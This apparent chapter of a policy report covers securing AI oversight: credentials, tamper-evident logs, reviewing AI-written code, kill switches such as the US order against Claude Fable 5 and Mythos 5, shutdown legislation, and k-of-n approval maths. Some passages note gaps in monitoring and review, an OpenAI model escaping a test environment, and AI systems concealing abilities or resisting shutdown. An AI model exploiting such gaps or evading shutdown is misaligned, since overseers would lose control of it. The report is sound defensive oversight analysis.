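Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. It also had to clear stored data in other systems so that credentials derived from the key would stop working. A defender who plans to revoke a key should therefore list every credential derived from it.

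When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to settle the question. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023, realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for this account, and waited six months to correct it. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Joyce (2024), a board member, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft has since made a significant effort to improve its basic security.

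### Limiting what one credential can do

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. For example, an outside evaluator may need to question a model for weeks but never need to copy its weights. The board applied the same idea to keys when it recommended that cloud companies consider separate keys for separate customers, so that a stolen key exposes fewer of them.

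Separation of duties divides a sensitive task between people. Whoever writes a change to the system prompt should not approve it, and neither the writer nor the approver should control the logs. This is hard for a small team. If one of three administrators is on leave, the person in charge of the logs may have to approve changes as well. Putting an outside party in charge of the logs avoids that conflict.

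*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for the most sensitive models. Two authorised people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must have passed the highest level of vetting. The draft builds on US government guidance, which suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. The guidance also warns that requiring two approvals can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response.

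Credentials that expire quickly are useful to a thief for less time. A 30-day credential stolen at a random moment will work for another 15 days on average, and an eight-hour credential for another four hours. The review board recommended replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. But the service that issues new credentials then becomes a possible single point of failure, because everyone may lose access if it breaks down. Microsoft's outage shows why a company may be tempted to stop replacing keys, and why it should rehearse replacing them.

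A hardware security module is a device that uses a key without revealing it. An intruder who takes over a connected computer may be able to request signatures for a while, but can't copy the key. The company needs a spare module or a protected backup of the key in case the device fails.

### Logs and emergency accounts

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. One way to make tampering visible is to give each entry a short code, calculated from the entry and the code before it:

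cᵢ = H(eᵢ, cᵢ₋₁).

Here eᵢ is the entry, cᵢ is its code, and H is a function chosen so that nobody can practically find two inputs that give the same result. If an administrator alters entry 5, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. If that party already holds the code for entry 100, nobody can rewrite the first 100 entries unnoticed. The outside party doesn't need to read the entries, which may contain private conversations.

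This method can't reveal an event that the log never recorded. Anthropic's faulty setting would probably have gone unnoticed, because other traffic would have kept producing new codes. Comparing the number of conversations on each platform with the number in the log could have exposed the gap.

Logs must also last long enough. The review board recommended keeping them for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. By that standard, Microsoft should have kept all its records of the 2016 key until at least 2025.

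An emergency account lets staff act when the normal login system fails or the usual approvers are unreachable. The company should keep the account's credentials offline, and any use should immediately alert several people, including someone outside the team. The account should be able to restore a safeguard or cut off access, but not release a model or copy its weights. Staff should test the account regularly and replace its credentials after each use.

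### RAND's security levels and Anthropic's commitments

The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five levels of security for model weights after interviewing 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Least privilege and access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Physical login keys and tracking of weight copies |
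| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, and approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware protection for logs and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a network with no outside connections |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3, so a company at SL2 may be well defended against outsiders and still depend on the honesty of every employee with access to the weights. RAND also focused on theft and left out tampering and loss. A company could therefore reach a high level even if one person could still rewrite the system prompt or delete the only backup.

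A company can lock away model weights because they are a digital object, but a credential inventory can't stop people from sharing what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that valuable knowledge about how to build AI can leak through a brief conversation.

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit helps because the weights of advanced models take up so much space. One terabyte, or a trillion bytes, would take about 28 hours to leave at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second it would take almost four months, which gives defenders much longer to notice. (These speeds are only illustrations.)

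Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in its recommendations for the industry. It suggests security roughly equal to SL4 once models can automate the work of large research teams or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For models that can automate research, it also recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't.

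Anthropic's own plans are more modest. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It aimed to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same plan, it wrote that AI could automate large research teams as soon as early 2027, so some of these improvements may come too late.

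Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the company has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that somebody had secretly altered or replaced a model. It would not detect changes like the ones made to Grok, because those were changes to the model's instructions rather than its weights.

The SL5 draft is a proposal rather than a commitment. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but this does not imply that either company endorses it. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

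### AI agents that hold credentials

AI agents now use credentials and write much of the software that enforces a company's rules. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code entering Anthropic's main systems. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic reports majority of internal code now AI-generated* (2026) describes employees moving into roles checking that work. An agent that can edit the program that counts signatures has the same power as the administrator who can change how many it requires.

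An inventory that lists "the coding agent" as one holder is misleading, because thousands of copies may share its credential. Each task should have its own credential that identifies who started the task and expires when the task ends. The agent should not inherit all the access of the employee who launched it.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. This monitoring is offline, meaning it examines activity afterwards, so it can find misuse but can't block it. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. In a letter, the office of US Representative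 Casar (2026) pressed Anthropic on which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A complete inventory would make that question easy to answer.

Human approval is the usual safeguard, but it becomes a formality when reviewers can't keep up with the volume of changes. Suppose agents submit 300 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, but five reviewers with six hours each have only 30, enough for 90 changes. If they approve everything anyway, 70 percent of the changes go through without a careful review, even though each has a human approval on record.

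The company could reserve human review for changes to permissions, logging, monitoring, standing instructions and the approval system. If these make up a tenth of the changes, reviewing them takes ten hours, which the five people can manage. The agents must not classify the changes themselves or be able to edit the rule for classifying them.

A dangerous change could still go unnoticed in ordinary code. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let AI-written experiments run without full human review only in confined environments with limited privileges, away from the weights. Code that runs near the weights must first pass testing and be cryptographically signed. The draft does not yet include measures specifically for AI systems that act against their developers, though many of its defences against spies would also help against them.

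AI can also review code. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report lists AI-assisted review among the measures that can block a change, separately from monitoring after the fact. A second copy of the same model adds little, because it will probably miss the same faults. A different model may help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

An auditor can test human and AI reviewers by planting faults, the same way they would test a safety committee. The auditor should also compare how long people spend on each approval with how long a careful reading takes.

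A company that suspects its coding agents may have to revoke their access immediately and then repair its systems without them. If its staff no longer understand the code, they may be unable to restore a safeguard or a backup. The company should therefore have people practise using all six powers without help from the agents.

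## Deciding who can shut a model down and who can restart it

People use the term "kill switch" for at least four ways of stopping an AI model, which differ in who can use them and what they leave untouched. Revoking an AI agent's credentials limits what the agent can reach, but it may keep running.

| Action | Who can usually take it | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a running task | The user, or whoever operates the agent | One job | Other copies of the model, and anything the job has already started elsewhere |
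| Cut off users | The developer, or a cloud company that resells access | Use by some or all customers | The developer's own use |
| Halt the model across data centres | The developer, together with every company that hosts the model | All copies on their computers | Copies on anyone else's computers |
| Disable chips | Whoever controls the chips' power or permission to run | Every model on those chips | Models on other chips |

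Halting a model across data centres can fail if one host is slow. Suppose a developer and three cloud companies each run the model, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping it within an hour of an order. All four will stop it in time only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

None of these actions recalls weights that somebody else already holds. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain a model once its developer has published the weights. Disabling chips comes closest, because the holder needs chips to run the model, but they can look for others.

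### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

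Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The legal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model, including Anthropic's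 foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

This only cut off users, though commentators called it a kill switch. Anthropic still had the weights, and the letter did not stop its American employees from running the models. The same order would do little to stop a model that was acting against its developer inside the company.

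The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act on the problem, and that other officials called the order a last resort. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that a letter to Anthropic could not affect. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

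### Who decided, and under what law

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, and legally he was a path set of one, because he didn't need any other official to agree. At least six other officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the national cyber director, joined the discussions beforehand, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve letters of this kind (S&P Global, 2026).

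The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The letter cited a rule on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

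Neither provision is likely to cover the use of a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the problem. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

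The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version, which is also possible but laborious. The regulations on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover compiled programs, so the mere possibility of copying a model seems a weak reason for them to cover access to it.

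Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible and thinks it fits the weights best. But an order limited to the weights would not affect ordinary users and would mainly bar Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

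These doubts matter even to someone who thinks the government was right about the danger. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties. Another company might have gone to court and kept its model running while it waited for a ruling.

The government did not publish the letter or its evidence. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, but the letter did not specify which military uses the department feared. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment, and referred the committee to its AI testing centre. Without that assessment, outsiders can't tell how much officials checked before acting on Amazon's warning.

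### How the government reversed the order

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would persuade him to restore access and who would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability.

In practice, Lutnick decided who could use the models again and when. On 26 June he allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's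 users regained access the next day, after almost 19 days without it. A legal technology company had sued the government on 23 June, but negotiation ended the controls, so the legal question remained open.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government staff for joint research, a significant amount of computing power and earlier access to its most capable models.

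The new classifier addressed the complaint about the jailbreak. The government had not said in advance what it would require, so it is less clear whether the other promises were a condition of restarting the models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the government set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers whose work the order interrupted had no say at any point.

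An official who can restart a model on their own authority can ask for something in return. There is no proof that anyone did so improperly here, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Pentagon had already blacklisted it for refusing to allow some military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with that dispute. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

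### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) proposed such a law on 23 July, soon after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses both that incident and the June order. The House referred the bill to committee, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

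The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing. A laboratory that trained such a system but sold no access to it would not be covered.

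The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system does something its developer did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- A system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
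- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These probably would not have covered the June case. Amazon had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards, but nobody had died and the model had not resisted control. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. A determined secretary might argue that a jailbroken model is disobeying its developer, which can count under the fourth heading. Either way, the bill leaves export law unchanged, so Commerce could send another letter.

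The Homeland Security Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. Like the June order, this gives little protection against the wrong person acting. The bill also says that the Homeland Security Secretary "may" order a shutdown and gives no other official that power, so nobody else could order one under the bill if the secretary refused.

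A company could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the shutdown would continue while the petition was pending. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. This limit would prevent the secretary from keeping a company waiting indefinitely, but it would also let the secretary refuse without giving reasons. The company could ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

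It also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for restarting a model, so a shutdown would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the action taken, but would have no deadline for doing so.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the $500 million threshold would lose a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days. A much larger company might be able to afford the $7.3 billion that a year of disobedience would cost, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

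The bill has a serious gap in how it treats switches that don't work. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The secretary must check that a company has carried out an order, but nothing requires it to practise beforehand. A company could discover in an emergency that its shutdown mechanism was broken, repair it three weeks later and face no penalty.

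### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

A British proposal does require practice. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from several parties. Under the text in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), regulations could allow the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre, or an AI system in one, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk.

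Data centre operators would need suitable equipment and a secure way to receive orders, and would have to hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could not resume work until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The Secretary of State would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.

The amendment gives operators a right to go to the High Court when the government itself steps in to enforce the rules, for example by closing a building or switching off a system. The court could then cancel the action or award compensation. The amendment does not mention the same right for an operator that obeys an order, though such an operator could probably still seek ordinary judicial review.

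The bill already contained a broader power with weaker checks. According to an MP in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*, this power lets the Secretary of State direct regulated companies on national security grounds, with wide discretion to do so without consulting them or giving reasons.

Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that the Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June. A kill switch was still only a proposal in September, when the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones put it forward in the Lords. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. That dependence also limits the switch, because closing a British data centre does not stop a model hosted abroad from serving British users.

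In October the government proposed its own clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their models and penalise companies that refuse. Smith objects that more regulation could delay British access to new models, and cites research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in the UK compared with the US. Inspection might give a minister better evidence for a shutdown, but it is separate from the power to order one.

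### Stop buttons, codes of conduct and chips

The EU AI Act requires that the people supervising a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used for hiring or running critical infrastructure, be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. This stops one organisation's system, but the model behind it may keep running for everyone else. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

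Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, relies on the model's behaviour. According to THE Journal, Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train a model. Even after training, a code like this would need a separate shutdown mechanism, because the model most in need of stopping may be one that has not learned to follow it.

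Controls built into chips could stop any model that runs on them. Under one proposal, which RAND researchers described in 2024, a chip would need a licence that expires unless the issuer renews it. The licence's length is hard to choose, as it is for expiring credentials. A 30-day licence would lapse too slowly in an emergency, but if licences lasted one day, a day-long failure of the issuer's system could stop every chip it licensed. Chips already in use without the feature would be unaffected.

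Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, argued in 2025 that a kill switch in hardware would be a gift to hackers. This objection is strong against a hidden remote control but weaker against a licence that the owner knows about and can renew without connecting the chip to a network. Hackers would still have a strong reason to steal the issuer's signing key.

| Arrangement | If nobody can or will act | If the wrong person acts |
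|---|---|---|
| UK amendment | Drills would expose broken equipment, but only the Secretary of State or a delegate could act | A minister would have to explain the order to Parliament, though only afterwards |
| EU stop button | A supervisor may miss the danger or fear blame for stopping work | The damage is limited to one system |
| Microsoft's draft code | A badly trained model may ignore the instruction | An obedient model would also stop for an intruder using an authorised account |
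| Chip licences | Chips stop by themselves when their licences expire | The issuer could cut off a rival, or a thief with the key could keep chips running |

### Making it easier to stop than to restart

A mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. Suppose a serious accident would cause 1,000 units of harm, each day without the model causes 1 unit, and a pause would prevent the accident. A one-day pause is then worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.1 percent, and a 30-day pause only if it is above 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why weak evidence can justify a short pause and why extending it requires better evidence.

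In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, consultant Ryoji Morii says that the power to shut down a model can be abused if too few people hold it, but that too many people may not agree in time. The arrangement that suits a company's safety officer would also suit a government. One official could order a brief stop, and a larger group would decide whether to extend it and when to restart the model.

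But a brief stop needs a rule for how it ends. If the order expires automatically, a dangerous model returns to full service whenever the group fails to meet. If it continues until the group agrees to end it, an absent or obstructive member can keep a harmless model offline. One compromise is to restore only limited service when the order expires, perhaps with an older model or with the riskiest functions switched off. Full service would then require the group's approval, and the law could set a deadline for the group to decide.

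The group that decides whether to restart the model should not consist only of the company's executives, who lose money while the model is off. The official who ordered the stop should not decide alone either, because he or she may not want to admit a mistake. Before restarting the model, the group needs to know what went wrong and whether someone who didn't make the repair has tested it. It should also confirm that the weights match the copy preserved at the shutdown. The American bill requires companies to preserve that copy, and the British amendment requires the review, so a better law could require both.

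Making restarts difficult can also discourage people from stopping a model at all. A safety officer may order a pause on a reasonable suspicion if they expect it to last a day, but might hesitate after seeing Fable stay offline for almost 19 days. A firm timetable for review would therefore make it easier to stop a model as well as to restart it.

### When hospitals and utilities depend on the model

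A pause is harder to justify when people rely on the model for essential work. A hospital may have to postpone treatment, and a utility may lose the tool it uses to find faults. If each day without the model does 20 units of harm, a one-day pause is justified only if the chance of the same accident is at least 2 percent, and a 30-day pause only if it is at least 60 percent. If the model is easy to stop, people who want to cause disruption could also try to have it shut down, as could a competitor with an exaggerated complaint.

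The June order was a mild test of these harms. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Removing a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder. Closing a whole data centre, as the British amendment would allow, could also shut down medical records systems and other services unrelated to AI.

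Under the American bill, the Homeland Security Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and must consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require hospitals or utilities to have their own backup. An earlier version from the same developer may have the same fault. Essential services should therefore be able to work for a time with another supplier's model or without any model, and should practise doing so.

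Governments could exempt essential users from a shutdown, much as Lutnick let selected organisations return to Mythos first. This is reasonable when the danger is customers misusing the model, because a hospital is unlikely to use it to attack anyone. But if the model itself is behaving dangerously, the exemption would leave it running where a failure could do the most harm.

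## Choosing how many people must approve

The group that decides when a model can restart needs a rule for how many members must agree. Under k-of-n approval, an action requires the agreement of any k of the n authorised holders. Raising k makes it harder for the wrong people to act, but it also means fewer absences are enough to stop the right people from acting.

Suppose that in a given year each holder has a probability c of coming under the control of someone who shouldn't control them. Each also has a probability u of being unavailable when the group needs to act. If these mishaps strike the holders independently, misuse becomes possible when at least k of them are compromised:

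misuse = Σ C(n, j) × cʲ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders out of n. Paralysis occurs when fewer than k holders are available:

paralysis = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − u)ʲ × uⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms from j = 0 to j = k − 1.

Take c as 2 percent and u as 10 percent, which are invented figures. For a 2-of-3 rule,

misuse = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

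paralysis = 0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.028.

For a 3-of-5 rule,

misuse = 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

paralysis = 0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0086.

| Rule | Misuse | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 10% |
| 1-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% | 27.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |

Adding holders while still requiring only one approval makes misuse more likely, and requiring everyone's approval makes paralysis more likely. The 2-of-3 rule reduces both risks compared with a single holder, and a 3-of-5 rule reduces them further.

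The paralysis figures are slightly too low, because a compromised holder can also refuse to approve. If that adds 2 percentage points to each holder's 10 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance of paralysis under a 2-of-3 rule rises from 2.8 to 4.0 percent.

### Events that affect every holder

The calculation makes large groups look very safe, but only because it assumes that nothing can compromise several holders at once. Now add a 0.5 percent chance of an event that compromises all of them. Misuse under 2-of-3 becomes

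0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.0062,

or 0.62 percent, and under 3-of-5 it becomes 0.51 percent. Before this change, moving from three holders to five made misuse about 15 times less likely. Now it reduces the risk by less than a fifth, and no number of extra holders can bring it below 0.5 percent.

In AI oversight, such common-cause failures usually come from something the holders share.

| What the holders share | How it could cause takeover | How it could cause loss |
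|---|---|---|
| An employer | An executive threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses to approve | The company closes the whole team |
| An appointer | The appointer fills every seat with compliant people | The appointer dismisses everyone and leaves the seats empty |
| A login system | An intruder with an administrator's account approves in every holder's name | An outage locks everyone out |
| A legal order | A government orders all the holders to approve | A government forbids all of them to act |

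Halving the shared risk to 0.25 percent while keeping three holders would reduce misuse to 0.37 percent, a bigger improvement than adding two holders. A company with three approvers in one department would therefore often gain more by replacing one with an outsider than by adding two more from that department.

An event that affects only some holders can still be dangerous, because anyone who controls k of the n holders can act, and anyone who controls n − k + 1 can block action. Under 3-of-5 both numbers are three, so no employer or appointer should have power over more than two holders. Under 2-of-3 the limit is one.

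### Stopping a model and releasing its weights

The right value of k depends on whether a wrongful action or a failure to act would do more harm. A defender can estimate the expected cost of each rule as

misuse × cost of a wrongful action + paralysis × cost of failing to act.

This assumes that compromised holders always misuse their power and that a genuine need to act arises once a year. If the need is rarer, the second term shrinks in proportion.

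Suppose a wrongful emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a dangerous model does 100. Nobody can reverse a release of model weights, so suppose a wrongful release does 1,000 units of harm and failing to make a justified one does 1. The table includes the 0.5 percent chance of an event that compromises every holder.

| Rule | Expected cost for an emergency stop | Expected cost for a release of weights |
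|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 0.16 | 63.5 |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 3-of-3 | 27.1 | 5.3 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.05 | 8.8 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86 | 5.1 |

With three holders, one approval is best for a stop and three are best for a release, which fits the principle that stopping a model should be easier than restarting it. By the formula, requiring two of five holders to approve a stop is even better than requiring one of three. But somebody has to find the second person, and the formula leaves out the harm a model could do during that delay.

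A release can usually wait for people to return from leave, so its u should be lower. If only 1 percent of holders stay out of reach for as long as the decision can wait, paralysis under 3-of-3 falls from 27 percent to 3 percent. The shared event is harder to deal with, and it accounts for 5 of the 5.1 units under 3-of-5, so efforts to make a release safer should focus on what the approvers have in common.

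### Splitting a key into pieces

Secret sharing builds k, the number of people who must approve, into the key, so an administrator can't change it by editing the program that counts approvals. Shamir gives the example of a company whose signature requires three executives, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices.

For a 2-of-3 rule, his method uses a straight line. Two points are enough to fix a line, but countless lines pass through one point. Suppose that the secret is 5, and that all arithmetic wraps round like a clock whose hours run from 0 to 10. The key's owner picks a slope at random, say 3, and gives holder number x the value of 5 + 3x:

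- Holder 1 gets 8.
- Holder 2 gets 0, because 11 wraps round to 0.
- Holder 3 gets 3, because 14 wraps round to 3.

If holders 1 and 2 combine their shares, they see that the line goes from 8 to 0 in one step, a rise of 3 on this clock. One step back from 8 gives the secret, 5. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives a share of 8. Real keys use much larger numbers. A rule that requires three holders uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

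The method has two practical weaknesses. The computer that combines the pieces briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who controls that computer can copy it. People who leave the company keep pieces that still work. To fix this, the owner has to change the key itself, because if the owner only gave out new pieces of the same key, enough former holders could still combine their old ones.

Requiring every piece of a key is especially risky. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his piece, so nobody could read the result and the association had to cancel the election. Turner reports that it then adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures. One lost piece would no longer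 prevent decryption, but two trustees acting together could now find out how individual members voted, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

### The key that protects internet names

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension lets computers check that these addresses are genuine, and the checks ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate called PTI.

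The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside experts use it to sign other keys at a public ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven experts to insert their cards before a device will work. Seven other experts hold pieces of the key that unlocks the backups, and any five of them can restore that key. None of the experts may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the naming system.

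With the invented values of c and u, and no shared events, a 3-of-7 threshold gives a misuse risk of 0.026 percent and a paralysis risk of 0.018 percent. A 5-of-7 threshold reduces the misuse risk to about 1 in 15 million but raises the paralysis risk to 2.6 percent. The higher threshold is reasonable for recovery, which should rarely be needed and can probably wait longer than a routine ceremony.

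Three dishonest experts could not use the root key by themselves. According to ICANN's slides on the system (hosted by RIPE NCC, Europe's internet registry, 2020), the experts take home only the keys to deposit boxes, while their cards stay in a safe at the site. The devices are in another safe, which a different person opens, and two more people must unlock the room together. A device can also destroy its copy of the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). This protection against theft increases the risk of losing the key.

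In February 2020, the lock on a safe failed the day before a ceremony. Davies (2020) recalls in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that a locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill it open, while staff worried that the experts would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late. More cardholders would not have helped, because the 3-of-7 rule did not cover the lock.

Two months later, the pandemic stopped the experts from travelling. ICANN had recruited them from around the world to make collusion difficult, but Davies calls this dispersal "your worst enemy" when recovering from such an event. Four of the seven experts sent their credentials to substitutes near the California site. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says the substitutes were ICANN staff. The outside experts watched remotely and could object. The group signed nine months of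 material instead of the usual three so that it would not need to meet again that year.

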